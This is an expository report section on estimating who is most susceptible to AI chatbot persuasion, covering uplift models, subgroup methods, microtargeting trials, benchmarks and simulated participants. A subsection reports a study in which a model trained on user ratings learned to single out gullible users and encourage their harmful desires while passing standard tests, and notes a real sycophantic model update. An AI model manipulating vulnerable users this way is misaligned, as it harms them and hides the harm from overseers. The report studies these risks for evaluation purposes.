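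Another check is to add an artificial effect to real data, varying it between people in a known way, and see which methods recover the pattern. Nie and Wager did this with data from a study of phone calls to voters, in which the calls had had almost no effect. They flipped some of the recorded outcomes to create an effect that varied with age and voting history. An evaluator could do the same with a trial's control group by splitting it at random into two and adding an effect to one half.

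### How the models have performed on held-out trial data

The most discouraging test comes from medicine. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They fitted each model to two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the other third. The table shows how well some of the models ranked patients by benefit in the first trial, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

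| Method | Data used for fitting | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Two random forests (T-learner) | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| X-learner with random forests | 0.890 | 0.496 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Two logistic regressions (T-learner) | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

The highest held-out score of any method was 0.524. Fitting the models to one trial and testing them on the other worked no better.

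One explanation is that the benefit of aspirin hardly varied with the recorded characteristics, in which case no method could have ranked the patients. But most of the models still produced a plausible-looking spread of individual effects, with some patients apparently helped and others harmed. The researchers also simulated trials of 20,000 patients in which the effects did vary. Logistic regressions of the correct form recovered the pattern, while the causal forest and the pair of random forests did poorly. A flexible method can therefore miss real differences between patients as well as produce spurious ones.

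Yadlowsky and colleagues got a similar result from two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment. They tested five ways of ranking patients, fitting models to one trial and evaluating them on the other. None was significantly better than random. Earlier papers had reported that effects varied between patients in the same trials, but Yadlowsky and colleagues found problems in the methods or reporting that cast doubt on some of those results.

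Uplift models have done better in marketing, where there is far more data. The advertising company Criteo has released pooled data from its incrementality tests, and the current version covers about 14 million users. The advertisements raised the purchase rate only from about 0.20% to 0.31%, but the effect varied widely among users. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) reports that splitting users at the median of a single feature could produce halves whose average effects differed by a factor of 12 to 65.

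Yadlowsky and colleagues fitted a causal forest to 320,000 Criteo users and tested it on another 320,000. The forest's AUTOC for website visits was 1.7 percentage points, with an interval of 1.5 to 1.9, so the forest had clearly identified users who responded more. A much simpler method, which ranked users by how likely they were to visit without any advertisement, had an AUTOC of 1.4 points. The two rankings had nearly identical Qini coefficients because the forest's advantage was confined to the top tenth of users.

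The people most likely to visit were therefore good targets for Criteo's advertisers, whereas the North American bank gained nothing by mailing the people most likely to buy. Evaluators can't easily guess which pattern a persuasion trial will follow, so they should always compare an uplift model with a simple ranking of people, for example by prior attitude.

Persuasion trials usually have thousands of participants, not hundreds of thousands. Li found almost no correlation between how methods ranked on 10,000 Criteo users and how they ranked on 100,000. In *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of home blood-pressure monitoring, all five models beat random targeting on held-out patients, but the differences between the models were too uncertain to identify the best one. An open conversation with a chatbot moves people much more than an advertisement does, which should make variation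 between people easier to find. But the stroke trials were larger than most persuasion trials, so researchers should expect a model's predictions to fail on held-out people until a test shows otherwise.

### Stable groups that people can describe

A forest's prediction for each person is hard to turn into a warning or a safeguard. Single trees give readable rules, such as "under 35 and undecided", but a little noise can change the first split and with it every group below. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, combine the two in a method called causal distillation trees:

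1. Fit any uplift model, the "teacher", to part of the data and predict each person's uplift.
2. Fit a small decision tree, the "student", that predicts the teacher's output from people's characteristics. Its leaves are the subgroups.
3. Estimate each subgroup's effect in held-out data.

The teacher's predictions are smoother than raw outcomes, so the student's splits depend less on chance. To choose between teachers, Huang and colleagues repeat the procedure on different samples and measure how much the subgroups overlap. For example, if two runs each put 200 people in the top group and 150 are in both, the overlap is 150 of the 250 people in either group, or 60%. In an HIV drug trial, the method produced more stable subgroups than existing approaches.

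In *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that subgroups built on individual predictions inherit those predictions' errors. They instead fit an ordinary decision tree to the outcome, then pick the leaf with the largest difference between treated and control people. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, this method found the most responsive group more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But their proof assumes that the population divides into groups whose members all respond alike, which seems unlikely for political attitudes.

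Stability is also weaker evidence than it appears. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a stable subgroup is not necessarily a natural type of person, and that stability does not make the confidence intervals valid. For example, an age cut-off of 35 may separate a 34-year-old and a 36-year-old who are almost identical. An evaluator should treat the rule that defines a subgroup as a convenient summary and confirm the effect in that subgroup with held-out data or, better, a new trial.

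### What no uplift model can identify

Suppose 50% of people act when treated and 40% when not. Let m be the share moved to act (the persuadables), p the share put off (the sleeping dogs), and s the share who would act either way (the sure things). The trial shows that

m + s = 50% and p + s = 40%.

These two equations have three unknowns. Since s could be anything from 0% to 40%, m lies anywhere from 10% to 50% and p anywhere from 0% to 40%, with m always 10 points higher than p. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 40% more precisely but would not narrow these ranges. In general, if q₁ and q₀ are the shares who act with and without treatment,

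max(0, q₁ − q₀) ≤ m ≤ min(q₁, 1 − q₀).

Grouping people by characteristics that predict the outcome well can narrow the range, because the same limits apply within each group. Here is the same trial with people divided into halves by past behaviour.

| | Act if treated | Act if not | Moved to act | Put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active half | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Inactive half | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
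| Everyone | 50% | 40% | 10% to 15% | 0% to 5% |

Splitting people into different halves could instead reveal backlash that the average hides. If the rates were 60% and 30% in one half and 40% and 50% in the other, the overall figures would be the same, but at least 15% of all people would have been moved to act and at least 5% deterred.

Real data usually leave a wide range for the share of people who are moved. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) calculated this range for Criteo users. Among the 5% of users with the highest predicted uplift, between 5% and 37% would visit the advertiser's site only if assigned to treatment.

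For the same reason, a conditional effect is a group average, not a person's susceptibility. In the top group of the worked example, 30 of 100 treated people signed and 16 of 100 control people did. This could mean that 14 in every 100 were moved to sign and nobody was put off, or that 30 were moved and 16 put off. A model that predicted this group's effect perfectly would give every member an uplift of 14 percentage points. Künzel and colleagues show that the conditional effect has the smallest average squared error of any available prediction of an individual's uplift. But if each person's choice is fixed under treatment and under control, their true uplift is 1, 0 or −1, so a prediction of 0.14 is wrong for everyone.

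The score also describes a response to one chatbot on one subject, relative to one control condition. People with high scores may have known little about the planning dispute and responded sensibly to new information. To find people susceptible to manipulation specifically, an evaluator would have to fit the model to the difference in effect between a manipulative chatbot and an honest one with the same goal, which would usually take many more participants.

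### Who else could use the scores

A model that finds vulnerable people could help a developer protect them, for example by adding warnings or stricter limits on persuasion, but it could equally help someone target them. Künzel and colleagues note that campaigns could use their turnout estimates to send mailers to the most responsive voters. In the worked example, a campaign limited to 200 conversations would gain about 12 signatures by choosing people at random and about 28 by choosing the top group, if the observed uplift held.

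This affects what an evaluator should publish. Criteo altered its data before release, mainly to protect privacy and business secrets. According to *The Comparison of Methods for Individual Treatment Effect Detection* (2019), the company sampled users unevenly so that nobody could work out the original uplift, removed the feature names and scrambled the feature values. Researchers can still use the data to compare uplift methods, but they can't tell what kind of person responded, and an outsider can't calculate scores for new customers.

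The same treatment would make data from a persuasion trial safer to share, but it would also hide which groups need protection. A reasonable compromise is to publish the effects in broad, prespecified groups, the held-out Qini curve and the analysis code, while giving only vetted researchers access to the fitted model and individual records. Publishing group effects would help manipulators somewhat, though a company with many users could measure those effects itself.

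The fitted model is more dangerous if it relies on characteristics that advertisers already hold, such as age, location and browsing history, because anyone who obtained it could score millions of people. A model that needs answers to a long psychological questionnaire is harder to misuse this way. Transcripts linked to individual characteristics and outcomes need particular care because they could help someone learn which arguments work on which people.

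Withholding the data also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Outsiders found the failures in the stroke trials and the problems in the blood-pressure papers by reanalysing patient records. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by running other researchers' code on the protected data and returning only group-level results.

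## Which groups the trials expose and which they miss

Trials of AI persuasion have found few reliable differences between groups of people. Most of the reliable ones concern what people already thought or knew about the issue, and even these depend on the outcome measured and the control condition.

### Prior opinion and knowledge

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who already supported a petition with those who did not. In the first study, participants counted as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters but raised signing mainly among supporters. The researchers relate this to the distinction in political science between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the pattern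 holds, evaluators who measure opinions will conclude that non-supporters are the susceptible group, while those who count signatures will conclude that supporters are.

The result for signing may also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio. Suppose a conversation multiplies everyone's odds of signing by 2.5. The share who sign would rise from 5% to about 12% among non-supporters and from 30% to about 52% among supporters. The odds ratio is the same for both groups, but supporters gain 22 percentage points and non-supporters only 7. Percentage points are the right measure for counting extra signatures but a poor guide to whether supporters are inherently easier to influence.

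*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the people being persuaded changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. After correction for multiple tests, only prior attitude and knowledge of the issue changed it significantly. The advantage was larger among people who initially agreed less, and it was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th.

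The trial measured the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which is the AI's effect minus theirs. It did not test whether AI moves most kinds of people about equally. Suppose the AI moves people under 30 by 20 points and people over 60 by 10, and human persuaders move them by 14 and 4. The advantage is 6 points in both groups, although the AI's effect is twice as large on the younger group. To find out who is susceptible to AI, an evaluator has to compare the AI with the neutral chat within each group.

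The same caution applies to the finding that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various human persuaders. The 48% includes people who would have changed sides after a neutral chat, so only the gap between the AI and the humans is a causal effect.

In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the heaviest users of their platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study. But they couldn't distinguish most of the differences across their 17 planned subgroups from chance. A later, unplanned analysis split people by their original position, with these effects in standard deviations:

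| Original position | Side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed basic income | for | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Supported basic income | against | 0.022 | 0.42 |

Opponents of basic income look more susceptible than supporters in the covert column and less susceptible in the open one. The covert gap could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect exposure, because the assistant worked arguments for basic income into conversations more easily than arguments against it. People it was meant to win over to the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income, compared with 1.8 for people it was meant to turn against the policy.

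The gap in the open conversations is probably real, since it is more than three times its approximate standard error. It could mean that supporters are easier to move or that the arguments against basic income are stronger, since each person's original position determined which side the chatbot argued. Randomly assigning the side for everyone would separate these explanations. Velez and colleagues did this only for people who started out neutral, and the covert group had just 99 of them.

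### A causal forest applied to AI-assisted stories

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, used causal forests to look for differences more systematically. Their system helps people write a story about their own life during some future event, such as a satellite cyberattack that stops card payments. It builds the opening from details the person supplies, then suggests continuations. The researchers ran one experiment on science funding with 1,007 people and another on satellite security with 894. They compared the system with an expert-written story on the same issue and with AI-assisted writing about something unrelated.

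Both experiments measured how close the issue felt to participants' own lives and whether they supported spending on it. The system increased the feeling of closeness by similar amounts in the two experiments. Its effect on support for spending was much larger for satellite security (0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert story) than for science funding (0.16).

The researchers fitted a separate forest for each combination of outcome and control, eight in all, then used linear regression to summarise how the effect changed with each trait. The table lists every reported association that was significant before correction. The q-value is the p-value adjusted for the other tests in the same forest.

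| Experiment | Outcome | Control | Trait | Change in effect per standard deviation of the trait | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Closeness | Unrelated writing | Familiarity with the issue | −0.36 | 0.001 or less |
| Science | Closeness | Unrelated writing | Age | −0.21 | 0.084 |
| Science | Closeness | Unrelated writing | Personal distress | −0.18 | 0.099 |
| Science | Attitude | Unrelated writing | Age | −0.18 | 0.913 |
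| Science | Closeness | Expert story | Income | −0.15 | 0.451 |
| Science | Attitude | Expert story | Vividness of imagination | +0.17 | 0.674 |
| Satellites | Closeness | Unrelated writing | Familiarity with the issue | −0.27 | 0.021 |
| Satellites | Closeness | Unrelated writing | Age | −0.21 | 0.134 |
| Satellites | Closeness | Expert story | Personal distress | +0.18 | 0.187 |

Only familiarity remained a significant predictor after correction for multiple tests, and only for closeness. Personal distress, a questionnaire score for how easily tense situations upset someone, predicted a smaller effect in the first experiment and a larger one in the second, though the two used different controls. An evaluator who had run only the second experiment, without correcting for multiple tests, might have concluded that anxious people are especially susceptible.

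Age is a more plausible candidate, because older age predicted smaller closeness effects in both experiments. Participants' general attitude to AI made no detectable difference in any of the eight forests, so there is no sign that disliking AI protected them.

The forests could easily have missed moderate differences. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. To be detected with the same power, a difference in effect between two halves of the sample would have to be twice as large, about 0.46. A planned comparison did find that, relative to the expert story, the system changed attitudes to science funding by 0.32 among less familiar people and hardly at all among the rest.

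Greater effects on people who know little about an issue are not necessarily a sign of vulnerability, since such people have more to learn.

### What political advertising and microtargeting add

The evidence on political advertising also suggests modest differences between groups. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The advertisements had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the small averages were not the result of large opposite effects in these groups cancelling out.

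This is only partly reassuring about chatbots. If an advertisement moves one group by 0.03 points on a five-point scale and another by 0.06, the difference hardly matters. The open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points on average, so if it moved one group twice as much as another, the difference would be large enough to matter.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues, by contrast, that research on digital platforms relies too heavily on averages. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but mobilised some groups differently from others. Such patterns are possible, but they need to be confirmed in new data.

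Trials of microtargeting, which means choosing or writing messages to suit a person's characteristics, test whether different people respond to different arguments. If they do, tailored messages should beat the best single message. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used machine learning to choose which advertisement to show to whom. In their first study, this targeting beat the alternative strategies by 70% or more on average. The advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic brought no further gain. As Velez and colleagues describe the results, untargeted messages also changed opinions on basic income, but only microtargeting clearly shifted an attitude related to immigration.

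Tests with language models have found less benefit from tailoring messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 a person's true political and demographic attributes, false ones or none. All three kinds of message were persuasive, but those based on true attributes did no better than the best generic message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no demonstrable gain from customised messages over a single generic one.

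Tailoring to personality has had more success, though by a weaker measure. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 2024) found small but consistent gains across four studies. They estimate that matching political messages to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people per 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated a message above the midpoint of a scale of how persuasive it seemed, which doesn't show that they changed their minds. In three later studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of ads tailored to personality.

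The best-known field evidence for psychological targeting has a design problem. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness produced up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied that Facebook had not randomly assigned people to the advertisements, so its delivery system may have shown the matched and mismatched versions to different audiences. The reported gains could therefore partly reflect who saw each version, though this does not show that psychological targeting fails.

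A group can be especially vulnerable to persuasion even if microtargeting fails. Suppose argument A moves group 1 by 12 points and group 2 by 3, while argument B moves them by 10 and 1. Tailoring doesn't help because A works better on both groups, yet group 1 is far more susceptible to either argument. Microtargeting studies mostly measure the benefit of matching messages to people, but an evaluator also needs to know whether some people respond strongly to every message.

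### Reading outcome rates as effects

Companies that want to keep customers often send offers to those most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility* (2018), the marketing scholar Eva Ascarza used two field experiments to show that offers do not necessarily have the largest effect on these customers. Like the bank that mailed the people most likely to buy, these companies mistake a high outcome rate, or level, for a large effect.

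An evaluator can also mistake a difference in outcome rates between countries for a difference in uplift. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether belief changes and actions differed between participants in the UK, the US and India. They found a difference on every measure in every domain, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries were significant. They describe these as broad differences in efficacy. But the tests pooled everyone in a country, including the roughly one third who read cards instead of talking to the chatbot, so the tests compared outcome rates rather than uplift.

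The table shows what such a test can get wrong, using three invented countries where two thirds of participants talk to a chatbot.

| Country | Sign after cards | Sign after the chatbot | Sign overall | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 26.7% | 10 points |
| B | 45% | 55% | 51.7% | 10 points |
| C | 10% | 35% | 26.7% | 25 points |

A pooled test would show a large difference between A and B, even though the chatbot is equally effective in both, and no difference between A and C, even though its effects differ most between those two.

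In the real study, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to sign or donate. The materials also differed. For example, each country had its own three policies, and one of India's policy questions concerned farm subsidies.

Testing whether uplift differs between the countries would take a larger study. If the three conditions were equal in size, the policy experiments had about 340 people per condition in India and 400 in the UK for comparing explicit steering with cards. With those numbers, the trial would have had 80% power only to detect a difference of about 14 points or more between the two countries' uplifts in petition signing, which is twice the average uplift of 7. Results from one country may not apply in another, as Akbulut and colleagues say, but their country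 tests do not establish that the chatbot's influence differed.

### Who never enters a trial

The trials can expose differences between common groups, such as prior supporters and people unfamiliar with an issue, if researchers measured the defining trait before the conversation. No analysis can show how the conversations affect a group that is absent from the sample.

The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited only adults. Ashkinaze and colleagues also required participants to have at least 100 previous submissions on the survey site Prolific, a 98% approval rating, and a desktop or laptop computer. They removed people who failed attention or comprehension checks or finished unusually fast. These rules improve the data, but they also exclude people who are distracted or struggle to follow instructions, and who might be easier to mislead.

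People also exclude themselves. Velez and colleagues could compare their participants with the voter files of the three states where they recruited.

| | All registered voters | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Registered Democrats | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| Voted in 2022 | 48.2% | 61.0% |
| Black (Florida only) | 12.4% | 6.4% |

Young adults were well represented, but the 6.4% is about 47 Black participants from Florida, divided among three groups, which is far too few to estimate an effect. Weighting their answers more heavily would correct their share of the average without adding information about them. Weighting also can't correct for traits missing from the voter file, such as loneliness or a willingness to trust strangers.

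Protecting participants creates another gap. In a pilot for the same study, a chatbot arguing that social media is good for mental health was instructed to drop the argument and offer support if a user showed signs of distress. That was the right decision, but it means the pilot could not measure how persuasion affects people in distress.

Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable people, mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future work. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every evening may be able to join an ordinary trial, but the trial will test a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it won't show what their usual chatbot could persuade them to do.

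### Rare and extreme responses

Suppose a conversation raises the chance of a harmful action by 30 percentage points in 1% of people and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is

0.01 × 30 = 0.3 percentage points.

A trial with 1,000 people in each group would have about 10 susceptible people in the treated group, and the conversation would cause about three extra actions, too few to tell from chance.

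An average of 0.3 points could also come from a tiny effect on everyone, which might matter much less. If nobody recorded the trait that defines the 1%, an uplift model can't use it to separate them from everyone else.

For opinions, an evaluator can look for extreme changes without knowing who is prone to them. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 1% of people by 30 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Detecting the resulting change of 0.3 in the average takes about 110,000 people per group without baseline data. If the evaluator instead counts people who moved at least 30 points from their baseline in the direction the chatbot argued for, and 2% of the control group do so by chance, the treated group's rate is about 3%. Detecting that difference takes about 3,900 people per group.

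The count is harder to interpret when the conversation also moves ordinary people. A general shift of 10 points would push many more of them past the 30-point mark, even without a special group. The evaluator could compare the chatbot with an honest persuader that has the same average effect. If the chatbot produced more extreme changes, that would suggest its influence is less evenly spread.

In a related analysis, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the whole distribution of answers in each group. Their system mainly reduced the number of people who felt that an issue had very little to do with them. Comparing distributions can show that a treatment changed one end of the distribution, but not which people moved or how far each moved.

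### Models that single out susceptible users

The differences described so far come from how people respond to a chatbot, but the chatbot may also treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce this without anyone intending it.

Researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful desire, such as a wish to use drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging the desire, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves. It encouraged their harmful desires and behaved properly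 with nearly everyone else.

The experiment made gameable users fairly easy to recognize. The researchers had another model write background details implying that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Real people do not describe themselves so clearly, and the thumbs-up feedback came from simulated users. The study therefore shows that this training incentive can produce selective harm, but not how often it does so in deployed systems.

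A low average rate of manipulation can mislead when few users are gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a test of 100 conversations with randomly chosen users will typically include two of them, and has a 13% chance of including none. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped only in part, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

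The incentive later appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, so the episode supports the concern about user feedback but not the finding about selective targeting.

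A small test by Velez and colleagues suggests that feedback can also discourage some kinds of persuasion. They took 437 opening messages from the covert group and generated a second reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. The difference came from the pairs in which the open version brought up basic income. Training on such scores would tend to penalise heavy-handed advocacy, but it would not protect a minority who welcome harmful encouragement, because a reward model reflects what people in general prefer unless it can identify that minority.

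An evaluator can test for selective treatment by giving a model pairs of conversations that are identical except for a sign of dependence or distress, and comparing how often it uses manipulative techniques. This exposes nobody to harm, but it measures only the model's propensity to manipulate, and simulated users can give unrealistic rates. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering.

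### Long relationships and effects that spread

Trust can grow with use. During the four weeks before the basic income experiment began, participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The change was small, and nobody knows how far the rise would continue over several years with a chatbot that remembers a person's history. The expert-persuader trials paired strangers, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective.

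Comparing long-standing users with new ones would be inconclusive, because people who found a chatbot unconvincing may have stopped using it. A better design would randomly vary some feature of the relationship, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and follow both groups for months. The analysis would have to include people who stop using the chatbot during the study.

Influence can also pass between people. If a participant persuades someone outside the trial, nobody records the change, and if they persuade someone in the control group, the measured uplift shrinks. The usual solution is to randomly assign whole households, workplaces or towns. This requires more people, because members of a group resemble one another. With m people in each group and a correlation of ρ between members' outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of

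1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 2. Even this design misses influence that crosses from one town to another or works through a whole country's news.

### Ways to reach the missing groups

**Oversampling** means recruiting a small group in much larger numbers than its share of the population. It is the most efficient way to measure effects in such a group when researchers can identify its members in advance, as with heavy users of companion chatbots. To estimate the average effect in the whole population, the analyst then has to weight each group by its population share. If a group is 1% of the population but half of the sample, its results count for 1% of that average.

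**Sequential enrichment** is useful when the evaluator has several candidate groups. A first trial covers everyone, and a second recruits only from the group with the largest apparent effect. The first estimate for that group is usually too high because the group was chosen for its high estimate, just as an uplift tree exaggerates the differences it selects. The evaluator should therefore estimate the effect from the second trial alone. Enrichment can't find a group that was absent from the first trial or too rare in it to detect.

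Clinical partners can help recruit people with a history of psychosis, severe depression or addiction, monitor them and step in if something goes wrong. People already in treatment may differ from those in crisis without care, who may be at greater risk. Trials with minors have a similar problem because parents normally have to consent, and those who do may also supervise their children's chatbot use more closely than other parents.

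Researchers cannot acceptably assign a manipulative chatbot to someone in crisis, even with a partner. They can study honest persuasion on a trivial subject, such as which film to watch, but susceptibility to that may be a poor predictor of susceptibility to serious harm. They also have to stop a trial if participants appear to be getting worse, and a trial stopped early gives an imprecise estimate that tends to exaggerate the harm.

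Incident reports can reveal groups and harms that nobody thought to study. They can't show uplift, because they have no control group. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a certain kind of crisis each week, whether or not they use a chatbot. A service with ten million weekly users would then have about 100 such crises a week among its users without causing any. People may also turn to a chatbot because a crisis has begun. Researchers can best use the reports to decide which traits to record and which groups to recruit for trials.

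Randomizing a protection avoids some of the ethical difficulty. A company that does not yet know whether a new safeguard for vulnerable users works could introduce it in random order and compare incidents between users who have it and users still waiting. If the safeguard halved a monthly incident rate of one in 100,000, detecting the change within a month would take about 4.8 million people per group. Only the largest services could run such a trial, and they could not justify delaying a safeguard already known to work.

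## How uplift trials compare with current persuasion evaluations

Most large trials of AI persuasion already assign people to groups at random, so their designers have little to learn from advertisers about control groups. Advertising practice adds measurement of exposure, holdout groups within a service that people already use, uplift models tested on people whose data wasn't used to fit them, and an estimate of the cost per person persuaded.

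The price per person moved is the easiest measure to add to an existing trial, because it is the cost of a conversation divided by its effect. In the comparison of frontier models by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side of an issue by 18.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 11.8. If each conversation cost $2.39, as when arranged through a survey site in the earlier campaign study, the two models would cost about $13 and $20 per person moved. If only 14% of the effect lasted for several months, as in the longest follow-up so far, those costs would rise to about $91 and $145. A campaign would therefore gain more from making the effect last than from switching from Grok 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

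### Benchmarks and model judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with automatic scoring. It needs no participants, so a developer can run it on every version of a model.

In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The model under test plays a persuader in conversation with a simulated user, on topics that range from ordinary controversies to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. Another model judges whether the tested model tried to persuade the user, regardless of the quality of the attempt.

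Akbulut and colleagues describe two other benchmarks. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery, tactics that keep users in the conversation, and "sneaking" (quietly changing the meaning of a user's text while rewording it). PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects their refusals.

All three measure propensity or willingness, which is useful when models differ in what they agree to do. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and a benchmark that counts attempts could have easily detected that difference. But in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four models argued their assigned side in almost every conversation. Counting attempts would have given them nearly the same score, although their effects ranged from 12 to 19 points.

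Evaluators can also use a model to score transcripts of real conversations. Chen and colleagues had one model compare small batches of transcripts and suggest what made some conversations more persuasive, which produced a list of ten strategies. A second model then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A research assistant checked 100 of these conversations, and the human and model ratings agreed to some extent on all ten strategies.

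Each extra point for urging the person to take action was associated with 0.38 more points of movement on a five-point opinion scale, while each extra point for citing sources and numbers was associated with almost none (0.007). By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that, across its eight prompting strategies, those that produced more checkable claims also changed opinions more. The correlation was 0.76, though the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

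One analysis compares individual conversations by a judge's impression of how prominent the evidence was, and the other compares strategies by their number of claims. Neither measures the effect of an extra fact on a given listener, because nobody randomized the facts.

### Simulated persuadees

Some evaluations replace the human listener with another model. In MakeMePay, one of OpenAI's older tests, a model playing a con artist tries to talk another model into giving it money. This lets evaluators test extreme techniques without harming anyone, but the result is useful only if the simulated person responds to persuasion as a real one would.

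Researchers often check simulated people by how closely their answers match those of real people, but this is a poor test of whether a simulation gets an effect right. Suppose real people's average support for a policy is 50 in the control group and 60 in the treated group. A simulation that gives 40 and 50 is wrong by 10 points in both groups but gets the effect right. Another that gives 54 and 56 is wrong by only 4 points in each group but shrinks the effect from 10 points to 2.

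*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a climate experiment with 11 interventions and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. The paper compared these predictions with those of two simple regressions fitted to human data. Errors below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

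| Predictions from | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. An error of 9 points is almost as large as the effect of a typical conversation in the *Levers* trial. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so an evaluator could not tell from realistic answers where the predicted effects were accurate.

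Li and Ji picked the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of real people in the control group, which is all an evaluator could do before running a trial. This prompt increased the error in predicted treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt reduced the models' overall errors to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but matching the control group did not consistently identify it as the better one.

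The simulations' errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change hardly predicted action among real participants, with a correlation of 0.11, but the correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers under the basic prompt. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. This is a serious fault if they are meant to replace petition signers, because people's attitudes and whether they sign often don't change together.

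The models in this test were small and old, the interventions were not conversations, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from human data. Current models may simulate effects better, but an evaluator would have to show this by comparing simulated effects with real ones for the kind of outcome that matters.

### How persuasive models are, and compared with whom

The *Levers* trial, published in *Science* in 2025, is the largest of the human trials. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 UK adults. Leading models moved opinion by about 10.6 points on a 0–100 scale relative to a group that had no persuasive conversation.

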